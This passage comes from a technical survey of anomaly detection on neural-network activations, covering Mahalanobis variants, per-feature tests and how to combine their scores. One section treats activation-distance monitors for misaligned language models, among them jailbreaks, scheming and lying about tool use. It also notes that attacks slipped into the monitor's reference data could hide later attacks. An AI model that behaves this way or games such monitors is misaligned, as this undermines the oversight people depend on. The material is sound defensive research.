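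The comparison shows that the low-variance components carry a signal, but it doesn't show that each one contributes much. Nine of the 512 terms make up less than 2% of a normal input's score, so dropping them could hardly have changed the result. Those nine components alone reached 88%, compared with 94% for the other 503 together. House numbers are also very unlike the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10.

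When anomalies are closer to the reference data, the low-variance axes can make them harder to detect. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and used CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies. The anomalies had clearly larger z-scores than normal images on the 120 axes with the most variance, but looked just like them on the remaining axes. Those axes still added noise to the sum, and the AUROC was only about 75%.

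### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance to remove this noise. They fit a second Gaussian to all the reference data, ignoring the classes, and subtract the distance it gives:

$$\text{RMD}(z)=\min_c M_c(z)-M_0(z).$$

Here $M_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$ under the shared covariance, and $M_0$ is the squared distance to the overall mean under the overall covariance. On an axis where all the classes have the same mean, the variance within classes equals the overall variance, so the axis's contributions to the two distances cancel. On an axis that separates the classes, the overall variance is much larger than the variance within a class, so the subtracted term is small and most of the class distance remains.

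In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the subtraction raised the AUROC to about 81%. Ren and colleagues also simulated Gaussian data in which the anomalies differed from the normal classes along only one axis. The plain distance reached 83.13%, and the relative distance separated the two groups perfectly.

Subtracting the background distance also amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. Apart from a constant, the relative distance is twice the logarithm of the background density divided by the density of the nearest class. The background density takes the place of the anomalous density in the Neyman–Pearson ratio, so the score suits anomalies that resemble the reference data in general but belong to none of the classes. If an anomaly departs from all the reference data along a shared axis, both distances increase by nearly the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the increase. Kamoi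 and Kobayashi found much of their signal along these axes.

Later results fit this account, at least on some networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports FPR95, the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of normal ones, for a ConvNeXtV2 image network. Using the relative distance lowered FPR95 from 30.3% to 28.1% on NINCO, a set of photographs chosen to contain none of the network's classes. But FPR95 rose from 30.4% to 33.2% on close-up images of textures, which look much less like the reference data.

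The benefit of the subtraction also depends on how the network was trained. Ren and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, on detecting requests that a virtual assistant was not designed to handle. Without any training on the task, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 75.48% to 91.98%. After fine-tuning on the normal requests, the plain distance reached 97.92% and the relative distance 97.62%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features irrelevant to the task.

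Training can make the plain distance worse at detecting outliers. Ren and colleagues trained a small network on DNA sequences from bacteria. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66% to 53%. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with the accuracy and ended at 69%.

### Estimating the covariance from limited data

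So far we have assumed that the variances $\lambda_i$ are known, but in practice we have to estimate them. The smallest variances, which receive the most weight, are the hardest to estimate.

With $n$ reference vectors, the estimated covariance has variance along at most $n-1$ axes. A thousand prompts with 4,096 activations each leave at least 3,097 directions in which the reference data do not vary. The matrix is then singular, meaning it has no inverse, and the formula would divide by zero. This is one reason to share a covariance between classes. ImageNet, the standard large photograph collection for training image classifiers, has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, so a typical class has fewer images than the 2,048 activations of a ResNet-50.

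Having more vectors than dimensions makes it possible to invert the estimated covariance matrix, but doesn't guarantee that the inverse is accurate. Suppose the data are Gaussian and the true variance is 1 in every direction. The estimated variances along the principal axes will then range from about $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory. The table applies this to 4,096 dimensions.

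| Reference vectors | Estimated variances (true value 1) | Mean score of new normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 8,200 |
| 40,960 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 4,550 |
| 409,600 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 4,140 |

The vectors used for fitting have a mean score of exactly 4,096 in every row. New normal inputs score higher because the fitted axes follow chance patterns in the sample and the fit underestimates the variance in directions where the sample happened to vary little. With 40,960 reference vectors, the gap is about 450, roughly five times the standard deviation of normal scores. A threshold set on the fitting data would flag nearly every new normal input, so the builder has to set it on data held back from the fit.

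The ranking is affected less. For a shift in a random direction, the gap between anomalous and normal scores, measured in standard deviations, is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of vectors. The gap shrinks by 29% with twice as many vectors as dimensions and by 5% with ten times as many. These figures assume independent samples, but activations at neighbouring tokens of one text are far from independent, so a million tokens may be equivalent to many fewer independent samples.

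The standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\tau I,\qquad \tau=\frac1d\sum_i\lambda_i ,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

Shrinkage keeps the axes the same and changes each variance $\lambda_i$ to $(1-\alpha)\lambda_i+\alpha\tau$. No variance can fall below $\alpha\tau$, so the inverse exists and no axis has a weight above $1/(\alpha\tau)$. At $\alpha=0$ the score is the Mahalanobis distance, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the Euclidean distance up to a constant. Increasing $\alpha$ gradually shifts the score from weighting all the z-scores equally to favouring those on high-variance axes. The Ledoit–Wolf formula sets $\alpha$ to make the covariance estimate as accurate as possible, but that value may not be the best for detecting anomalies.

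Shrinkage and the pseudo-inverse, two common remedies when the covariance matrix has no inverse, make opposite assumptions about directions in which the reference data never varied. Shrinkage gives these directions the largest weight, so any movement along them looks highly suspicious, while the pseudo-inverse gives them no weight. In experiments on models with a trusted and an untrusted persona, Johnston and colleagues also tried a distance along only the top principal components, which likewise ignores the low-variance directions. With few reference data, the choice of remedy could matter as much as the choice of distance, but papers often mention it only in passing.

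### Neighbours, local density and mixtures

Other full-dimensional scores avoid fitting a single Gaussian. The simplest is the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference vector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* first scales every vector to length 1:

$$S_k(z)=\lVert \hat z-\hat z_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad \hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert},$$

where $\hat z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the scaled reference vectors. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so this score compares directions only. It can follow clusters of any shape, but it does not rescale the axes, and small departures along low-variance directions hardly affect it. It is also exposed to the hubs and anti-hubs described earlier.

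The local outlier factor, which Johnston and colleagues also tried on the activations in each layer, corrects for differences in density. Let $r_k(o)$ be the distance from a reference vector $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, and $N_k(z)$ the $k$ nearest reference vectors to $z$. The local density at $z$ is

$$\rho_k(z)=\left[\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(z)}\max\bigl(r_k(o),\lVert z-o\rVert\bigr)\right]^{-1},$$

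and the score is the average density at the neighbours divided by the density at $z$:

$$\text{LOF}_k(z)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(z)}\frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(z)} .$$

A value near 1 means that $z$ lies in a region about as dense as the regions around its neighbours. An input moderately far from a tight cluster can therefore score higher than one equally far from a loose cluster. Both neighbour methods require storing all or a sample of the reference vectors, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean and the inverse covariance.

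A Gaussian mixture describes the reference data as several Gaussian clusters, each with its own share $\pi_m$, mean and covariance, and scores an input by its improbability:

$$S(z)=-\log\sum_m \pi_m\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_m,\Sigma_m).$$

The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance is based on a restricted Gaussian mixture, with one cluster per class, equal weights, a shared covariance and only the nearest cluster counted. Lifting these restrictions should give a better fit, but there are again too few samples to estimate each additional covariance well. According to Müller and Hein, Gaussian mixtures have worked in small experiments that changed the network's training, but nobody has yet made them work on an ordinary pretrained network at ImageNet scale.

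### Removing differences in length

Müller and Hein asked why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others of similar quality. It missed 58.2% of the anomalies in NINCO when applied to a SwinV2 network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, but only 31.3% when applied to a vision transformer (ViT) with 84.5% accuracy.

They traced the difference to the lengths of the activation vectors. If each class were Gaussian with the shared covariance, the vectors within a class should all have about the same length, for the reasons given in the last section. This roughly held in the ViT, but in SwinV2 the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. A shared covariance then underestimates the spread of classes with long vectors and overestimates the spread of classes with short ones. The outlier score rose with vector length for both normal and anomalous images, so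 anomalies with short vectors passed as normal. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce short vectors, which may be why the distance had failed on some seemingly easy test images.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. On NINCO this reduced SwinV2's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five sets of anomalies. The average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three networks did worse. Two of the three were ViTs trained with the same recipe as the one above, whose vector lengths were already regular. Part of the average drop comes from one extreme case, a ResNet-50 trained by a contrastive method, where the rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%.

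Dividing by length has a cost, because an anomaly that changes only the length of a vector becomes invisible. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, therefore made the correction adjustable. They replace $z$ with

$$\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta=0$ leaves the vector alone and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. The best value of $\beta$ varied widely between networks and between sets of anomalies, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. To choose it without seeing anomalies, they multiply two measurements of the reference data. One is the local intrinsic dimension, and the other is how steeply the variances within classes fall from one principal axis to the next. They pick the value of $\beta$ at which this product has its clearest peak or trough.

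Over 12 networks, this rule gave an average FPR95 of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for Mahalanobis++ and 37.2% for the plain distance. The 0.7-point gain over Mahalanobis++ is small for a rule with this many choices. Janiak and colleagues' analysis of the axes is more informative. They recomputed FPR95 using only the first $K$ axes, and then only the last $K$. Some networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance axes, while others needed most of the axes. One ViT did best mainly with the low-variance axes. Kamoi and Kobayashi, and Ren and colleagues, may therefore both be right about the networks and anomalies they studied.

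A third repair uses the distances to all the classes. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that a normal image tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes have a high variance. An anomaly is more often far from every class, and its distances vary less. They compute the class distances as in Mahalanobis++ and subtract a multiple of their variance from the smallest one:

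$$S(z)=\min_c M_c(\hat z)-\alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c\!\left[M_c(\hat z)\right].$$

On three ImageNet networks, this reduced the average FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. The variance alone detected anomalies poorly, with an AUROC of 59.9%. Kim and Yoon tuned $\alpha$ on validation images that included anomalies, some from the same source as one of the test sets, so their detector used slightly more information than reference data alone. The method also needs classes, which a collection of ordinary prompts may not have.

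All three groups used the same five sets of anomalies for ImageNet, so their averages show how much depends on the choice of networks.

| Average FPR95 (%) | Networks | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Hein | 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 | 48.9 |
| Janiak and colleagues | 12 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 40.1 |
| Kim and Yoon | 3 | 62.9 | 47.4 | 63.1 |

Normalising the length helped in every row, by 1 to 15 points. Mahalanobis++ also beat the nearest-neighbour distance in every row. The plain distance beat it only narrowly in the last row, where its average AUROC was lower, at 80.2% against 83.4%. On the smaller CIFAR-10 task, Kim and Yoon found that nearest neighbours had the best AUROC of any method they tested.

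### Misaligned language models

There is less evidence on language models, and most of it concerns the plain distance. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested it as an addition to a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, covers seven kinds of misbehaviour that they kept out of the guard model's training data, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), extreme flattery, scheming and lying about using software tools.

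The distance was computed using a mean and covariance fitted to the guard model's last-layer activations at the final token of safe conversations. The combined score was the guard model's score plus $\lambda$ times this distance, with $\lambda$ set as large as possible without reducing detection of the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

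For a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, adding the distance raised the average share of misbehaviour detected from 38.8% to 44.8%. Adding perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, raised it to 43.1%. An appendix also lists 43.1% for the distance, in what appears to be the same setting, so it is uncertain whether the distance beat perplexity for this model. The distance was the better addition for five of the six models in the study.

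Results varied widely around the average. Detection of jailbreaks rose from 46.3% to 64.7%, but detection of insecure code rose only from zero to 1.8%. Averaging activations over all the tokens, or taking them from the original Gemma model instead of the trained guard model, removed nearly all of the improvement. Feng and colleagues report results for the distance only in combination with a guard model, so their figures measure what it adds to a classifier, not how well it ranks conversations by itself.

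They also translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the reference data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but combining it with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data lowered the rate to 7.6% without reducing the detection of misbehaviour. The added examples increase the estimated variance in the directions that distinguish Swahili, so those directions count less in the score. A few unnoticed attacks in the reference data could hide later attacks in the same way.

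## Scoring one feature at a time and combining the scores

A per-feature detector estimates how each entry of the activation vector varies in the reference data, scores each entry of a new vector separately, and combines the scores into one number. This avoids estimating a full covariance matrix, but it ignores how activations vary together. Choosing how to combine the scores is harder than scoring each entry, because thousands of ordinary entries can easily hide one very unusual one.

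### Scores for a single feature

The simplest per-feature score is the z-score, this time along the network's own coordinates instead of the principal axes:

$$z_j=\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of entry $j$ in the reference data. The builder needs only these two numbers per entry. Ranking values by $|z_j|$ assumes that values become rarer with distance from the mean, and equally so on both sides. Converting a z-score into a probability also requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. A Gaussian feature is four or more standard deviations from its mean about once in 16,000 inputs. A feature with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, gets that far about once in 290.

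A histogram makes fewer assumptions about shape. Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, build one for each feature and scale it so that the tallest bin has height 1. If $h_j(x_j)$ is the height of the bin containing $x_j$, the outlier score is

$$\text{HBOS}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log\frac{1}{h_j(x_j)} .$$

The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of reference values. Goldstein and Dengel recommend equal numbers when a distribution has gaps or a long tail. With equal widths, the running time grows linearly with the amount of data. On a million records with 15 features, HBOS took 38 seconds, while the local outlier factor, which has to search for neighbours, took almost 24 hours.

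A histogram can also detect values that fall in a gap in the reference data. Suppose a feature's reference values are split equally between values close to −1 and values close to +1. A new value of 0 is at the mean, so its z-score is 0, but it falls in an empty bin. The formula gives an empty bin an infinite score, so the builder has to set a cap. A value just outside the reference range may then score the same as one far outside it.

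Tail probabilities avoid the choice of bins. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, compute two shares for each feature:

$$L_j=\text{share of reference values}\le x_j,\qquad R_j=\text{share of reference values}\ge x_j .$$

If either share is small, $x_j$ is in a tail. ECOD then computes three totals over the features. The first two are $-\sum_j\log L_j$ and $-\sum_j\log R_j$, and the third uses the term for each feature's longer tail, as judged by the feature's skewness. The largest total is the outlier score. ECOD has no settings to tune, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of vectors times the number of features.

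*COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed the same formula. COPOD is named after copulas, functions that describe how features depend on each other, but its derivation replaces the joint probability with a product of single-feature tail probabilities, which ignores that dependence. Both papers report an average AUROC of 0.82 on 30 data sets. COPOD is also fast enough for activations. On a laptop, it scored 10,000 random vectors with 10,000 entries each in 55 seconds.

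Neither method would flag the value 0 in the example above, because half the reference values lie on each side of it. Li, Zhao and colleagues report that ECOD does worse when the anomalies are not in the tail of any feature, and give two data sets as examples.

An empirical p-value can turn any of these scores into a probability. Let $s_j$ be a score for feature $j$, such as $|z_j|$, and let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be reference vectors that the builder held back when fitting it. Then

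$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_j(x_i)\ge s_j(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If the new input is normal, it is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ values, so $p_j$ is at most $t$ with probability at most $t$, whatever the shape of the distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this guarantee holds only on average over the reference sets the builder might have drawn. With an unlucky set, the false positive rate can stay above the intended level for as long as the detector is in use.

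### Adding up the evidence

The formulas below assume that the features are independent, which activations generally are not. The most familiar rule adds the squared z-scores:

$$Q=\sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j^2 .$$

This is the squared diagonal Mahalanobis distance. If the features are independent standard Gaussians, it has a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, so its mean is $d$ and its variance is $2d$, as before.

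Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values instead:

$$F=-2\sum_{j=1}^{d}\ln p_j .$$

For a normal input, $F$ has a chi-squared distribution with $2d$ degrees of freedom. For Gaussian features, $F$ ranks inputs much as $Q$ does, because the logarithm of a small Gaussian p-value is roughly proportional to $z^2$.

HBOS, ECOD and COPOD also add up evidence from every feature. HBOS sums the negative logs of the histogram heights, each relative to its histogram's peak. For a Gaussian curve this relative height is $e^{-z^2/2}$, so with Gaussian features and fine bins, HBOS is half of $Q$. Each total in ECOD is half of Fisher's statistic for one-sided p-values. All three methods should therefore have about as much difficulty with sparse anomalies as the sum of squares.

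ECOD uses one-sided p-values, which makes it sensitive to the direction in which features shift. If 4,096 independent standard Gaussian features all rise by 0.3 standard deviations, the right-tail total increases by about 19 of its own standard deviations. If half the features rise by 0.3 and the other half fall by 0.3, the total increases by only 1.7 standard deviations. The sum of squares increases by 4.1 of its own standard deviations in both cases. In a table of medical measurements, high values of many features may all indicate illness. In a neural network, the sign of an activation often has no shared meaning across features, so there is less reason to expect anomalies to push most features the same way.

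### Looking for extremes

Another approach is to use only the most extreme feature, $M=\max_j|z_j|$. The detector flags an input when the smallest p-value satisfies

$$\min_j p_j\le\frac{\alpha}{d},$$

where $\alpha$ is the intended false positive rate. Dividing by $d$ is the Bonferroni correction. Each of the $d$ features raises a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha/d$, so the probability of any false alarm is at most $\alpha$, even if the features are correlated. For 4,096 features and a 5% rate, the cutoff is a p-value of about 0.000012, or 4.37 standard deviations for a Gaussian feature.

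This rule needs accurate p-values far out in the tails. If all the features had Laplace distributions and the builder treated them as Gaussian, a normal input would have on average eight or nine features beyond 4.37 standard deviations, and the detector would flag nearly every input. The builder could restore the 5% false positive rate by setting the cutoff from held-out normal data, but the cutoff would then be about 8 standard deviations, and the detector would usually miss a feature shifted by 5. If only some features have heavy tails, those features still determine the cutoff for the rest.

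Empirical p-values put every feature on the same scale, but they require a lot of data. With $n$ reference vectors, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so reaching $0.05/4096$ takes about 82,000 of them. With 10,000, the smallest p-value is about 0.0001, and a third of normal inputs would have at least one feature at that limit. The detector could not distinguish these inputs from one with a feature 20 standard deviations from its mean.

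Simes' test sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(d)}$, and flags the input if

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i\,\alpha}{d}\quad\text{for some } i .$$

For $i=1$ this is the Bonferroni rule. The test can also flag an input when no single feature is extreme enough for Bonferroni, for example when ten features have p-values below $10\alpha/d$.

### Counting moderately unusual features

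Higher criticism asks whether too many features are unusual, without requiring any one of them to be extreme. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, take the name from a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the surplus over chance in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin do this at every level up to some $\alpha_0$ and keep the largest result:

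$$HC=\max_{1\le i\le\alpha_0 d}\ \frac{\sqrt d\,\left(i/d-p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1-p_{(i)}\right)}} .$$

Here $i/d$ is the share of features with p-values of at most $p_{(i)}$, and $p_{(i)}$ is the share we would expect by chance.

The Berk–Jones statistic compares the same two shares with a likelihood ratio:

$$BJ=d\max_{1\le i\le d/2}K\!\left(\tfrac{i}{d},p_{(i)}\right),\qquad K(t,x)=t\ln\frac{t}{x}+(1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-x},$$

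with $K$ set to zero when $t\le x$. For a moderate surplus, $BJ$ is about half the square of $HC$. They differ most for a single extreme feature. If one of 4,096 features is 5 standard deviations from its mean and the rest are ordinary, that feature alone makes $HC$ about 21. It contributes about 5 to $BJ$, as much as a surplus of roughly 3 standard deviations would.

Because $HC$ is sensitive to its smallest p-value, it can be large even for normal inputs. The term for $i=1$ exceeds 4.2 on about 5% of them, so a detector with a 5% false positive rate needs a cutoff above 4.2. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a version that skips p-values below $1/d$, which worked better in their simulations. With 4,096 Gaussian features, this version skips any feature more than 3.67 standard deviations from its mean, so it would almost entirely miss an anomaly confined to one feature.

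### An example with 4,096 features

We can compare the sum and the maximum by calculating how each performs on 4,096 independent standard Gaussian features, with each cutoff set to flag 5% of normal inputs. The cutoff is 4,246 for the sum of squares and 4.37 for the largest absolute value. The table shows the share of anomalies that each rule catches.

| Anomaly | Sum of squares | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
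| 1 feature shifted by 5 standard deviations | 9% | 75% |
| 8 features shifted by 3 | 20% | 54% |
| 64 features shifted by 2 | 87% | 46% |
| All 4,096 features shifted by 0.3 | 99% | 10% |

As in the earlier calculation with one shifted entry, noise from the other features hides a single shift in the sum. The maximum usually detects it, because a feature centred on 5 usually exceeds the threshold of 4.37. When every feature shifts by 0.3, the sum increases by about 369, or four standard deviations, but the maximum hardly changes because the shift makes a feature only about twice as likely to reach 4.37.

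Fisher's method gives almost the same results as the sum, detecting the single shift about 8% of the time and the shift in every feature about 99% of the time. Higher criticism with all the p-values included detects the single shift nearly as often as the maximum does, but it detects the shift in every feature less often than the sum does. When every feature shifts, for example, about 472 features would be significant at the 10% level, compared with 410 expected without a shift. That difference is 3.2 standard deviations, which is usually too small to reach the cutoff.

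Detection is difficult because the direction of the anomaly is unknown. A probe that had learned this direction from labelled examples would catch more than 99.9% of either kind of anomaly at the same false positive rate. The sum of squares weights every direction equally, while the maximum is taken over only the 4,096 coordinate axes.

A builder who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can run both rules and allow each a false positive rate of 2.5%. Together they catch about 70% of the shifts in a single feature and 97% of the shifts in every feature, only slightly less than the better rule catches in each case. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar strategy on generative models. It cites a proof that no single statistic is best against every kind of OOD input, and combines two statistics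 by applying Fisher's method to their empirical p-values.

One of their two statistics is a typicality test, which for standard Gaussian data flags vectors whose squared length is unusually small or large. The usual sum of squares flags only large values, so it would miss an activation vector with every entry exactly at its mean. That vector would score zero, while normal vectors in this example score about 4,096 and almost never below 3,700. The maximum would miss it too.

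### Sparse and dense anomalies

The number of shifted features largely determines which rule works best. Suppose that $S$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian features shift by $A$ standard deviations, up or down. The shifts raise the sum of squares by $SA^2$ on average, and the sum's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2d}$, so the sum works when $SA^2$ is much larger than $\sqrt d$. If only one feature shifts, $A$ must be well above $d^{1/4}$, which is 8 when $d$ is 4,096. Taking the maximum works with a smaller shift, somewhat above $\sqrt{2\ln d}$, or 4.1, because the largest of $d$ unshifted values is about that size. As $d$ grows, $d^{1/4}$ increases much faster than $\sqrt{2\ln d}$.

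Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, show when each rule is nearly optimal as $d$ goes to infinity. The sum of squares is essentially optimal when at least about $\sqrt d$ features shift, and the maximum is optimal when at most about $d^{1/4}$ do. For 4,096 features, these limits are 64 and 8. They are only orders of magnitude, but they agree with the table, where the sum starts to outperform the maximum somewhere between 8 and 64 shifted features.

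Between the two limits, higher criticism can in theory detect shifts that are too small for either rule. Donoho and Jin write the number of shifted features as $d^{1-\beta}$ and the size of the shift as $\sqrt{2r\ln d}$. For $\beta$ between ½ and 1, reliable detection is possible in the limit only if $r$ exceeds

$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1.\end{cases}$$

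Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary and doesn't require the number of shifted features or the size of the shift as inputs. Berk–Jones has the same boundary. The maximum needs $r>(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ at every $\beta$, which is a stricter condition when $\beta$ is below ¾. Donoho and Jin show that the same condition applies to a procedure for controlling false discoveries that reduces to Simes' test when used only to test whether any feature has shifted. Fisher's method fails for every $\beta$ above ½ if the shift is at most $\sqrt{2\ln d}$.

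With $d=4{,}096$ and $\beta=0.6$, about 28 features shift. In theory, higher criticism can detect shifts above 1.3 standard deviations and the maximum can detect shifts above 1.5, so the advantage of higher criticism is not large.

Higher criticism gains its advantage by counting features above cutoffs well beyond the size of the shift. Donoho and Jin's simulation shifts 1,000 of a million features upward by 2.04. About 20,700 features would exceed 2.04 by chance, and the shift adds about 480, a surplus of 3.4 standard deviations. Only about 23 would exceed 4.08 by chance, but the shift adds 21, a surplus of 4.3 standard deviations. In theory, when the shifts are small, the most informative cutoff is twice the size of the shift.

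The theory may be a poor guide for most activation vectors, which have far fewer than a million features. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected surplus for $\beta=½$ and $r=0.05$, where higher criticism must eventually succeed as the number of features grows. With a million features, the surplus was 1.64 standard deviations, below the theory's typical $HC$ of 2.29 for purely normal data. With ten billion features, it was still below the normal level. Higher criticism also requires knowing how each feature is distributed in normal data, as *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) notes, but in practice the builder has to estimate this. An error of a few per cent in thousands of moderately small p-values can look like the surplus the method is meant to detect.

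Neither summing the scores nor taking the largest is better in general. For activations, the choice depends on how many features a typical anomaly shifts, which has to be found by experiment. That number depends on the coordinates. A shift of 19.2 standard deviations along one direction becomes a shift of 0.3 in each of 4,096 features if the direction lies equally between all the axes. Taking the largest score would catch the shift every time if one of the coordinates were that direction.

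### Results on tables of data

The largest comparison of these methods uses tables such as medical records and network logs. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 label-free detectors on 57 data sets and found none significantly better than all the rest. The ECOD and COPOD papers had each reported that their own method came first on 30 data sets, and two of their authors also worked on *ADBench*.

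The per-feature methods did at least as well as methods that use distances to neighbours. The table shows averages of the AUROC ranks that Han and colleagues report for 44 of the data sets, all tabular. A rank of 1 is best and 14 worst.

| Method | What it uses | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Random splits on one feature at a time | 4.7 |
| ECOD | Single-feature tail probabilities | 5.6 |
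| COPOD | Single-feature tail probabilities | 5.8 |
| HBOS | Single-feature histograms | 6.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the $k$-th neighbour | 6.3 |
| Local outlier factor | Density relative to neighbours | 8.9 |

ECOD and COPOD have the same published formulas but gave different results on many data sets, so the programs Han and colleagues ran probably differ in some detail. HBOS, ECOD and COPOD were also among the fastest methods.

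The scores behind these averages vary widely between data sets. On Musk, which uses 166 features to describe molecules, HBOS separated the anomalies perfectly, while nearest neighbours had an AUROC of only 0.70. On Vowels, which has 12 features, nearest neighbours reached 0.97 and ECOD, at 0.46, was slightly worse than chance.

To find out why methods differ, Han and colleagues generated four kinds of artificial anomalies. The local outlier factor was best at detecting points unusual for their neighbourhood. Nearest neighbours were best at detecting points scattered widely over the whole space, and points that kept each feature's usual distribution but lost the relations between features. Goldstein and Dengel had already found that HBOS was weak at detecting local anomalies. On a set of handwritten digits with such anomalies, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.99 for nearest neighbours.

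This ranking may not carry over to activations for several reasons, the most obvious being dimension. Of the 47 ordinary tables in ADBench, 41 have fewer than 100 features, and many have fewer than ten. With nine independent Gaussian features, the sum of squares catches a single shift of 5 standard deviations 96% of the time, and the maximum catches it 99% of the time. The choice of combination rule hardly matters in a table that small, but in the 4,096-feature example it changed the detection rate from 9% to 75%. HBOS, ECOD and COPOD all add their scores, so good results with nine features are no evidence that they can find a sparse anomaly among thousands.

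People usually choose the columns of a table because each one means something, so an extreme blood pressure or transaction amount is suspicious in itself. The coordinates of a network's activations are learned in training, and an anomaly may not produce an extreme value in any one of them.

Han and colleagues also fitted their detectors to data that contained anomalies, at the same rate as the test data, whereas a detector for activations is usually fitted to inputs that its builder believes to be normal. This contamination lowers performance. When they copied each anomaly until it appeared six times, the median AUROC of the detectors that used no labels fell by about 16%.

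Ten of the 57 data sets are closer to the problem of detecting unusual activations. Han and colleagues made them by passing images through a ResNet-18 and text through BERT, producing vectors of 512 and 768 entries respectively. In most of the image sets, one class is treated as normal and a small sample of images from the others as anomalies. Han and colleagues left these ten sets out of their experiments on types of anomaly, partly because their method for modelling relations between features needed too much computation at that dimension.

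## Per-neuron and per-channel tests on real networks

A detector can combine per-feature scores first within each layer and then across layers. Researchers have tried per-feature scores on image, speech and language models. In most of these experiments, the choice or combination of layers mattered at least as much as the rule for combining features.

### A p-value for every channel

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, built a detector for image classifiers entirely from p-values. At every layer, the detector takes the largest value in each channel's grid of activations and compares it with the same channel's largest values on training images of the class the network predicts for the new image. The channel's p-value is the share of those training images with values at least as high or the share with values at least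 as low, whichever is smaller, so unusually weak and unusually strong responses both get low p-values.

MaSF (max, Simes, Fisher) combines the p-values within each layer using Simes' test, then combines the layers using Fisher's method. Fisher's method normally compares its total with a chi-squared distribution, which assumes that the layers are independent. Because a network's layers are strongly correlated, MaSF instead compares the total with the totals of normal images from the same class. This prevents correlation from distorting the false positive rate, but correlation still makes the total vary more between normal images, which weakens the detector.

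The benchmark came from Lee and colleagues, who introduced the class-conditional Mahalanobis score. It uses two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet-34, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. For each trained network, images from three other collections serve as anomalies. With thresholds that flagged 5% of normal images, MaSF detected 96.4% of anomalies on average. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector detected 86.1%, and GRAM, a detector based on products between channels, detected 94.9%.

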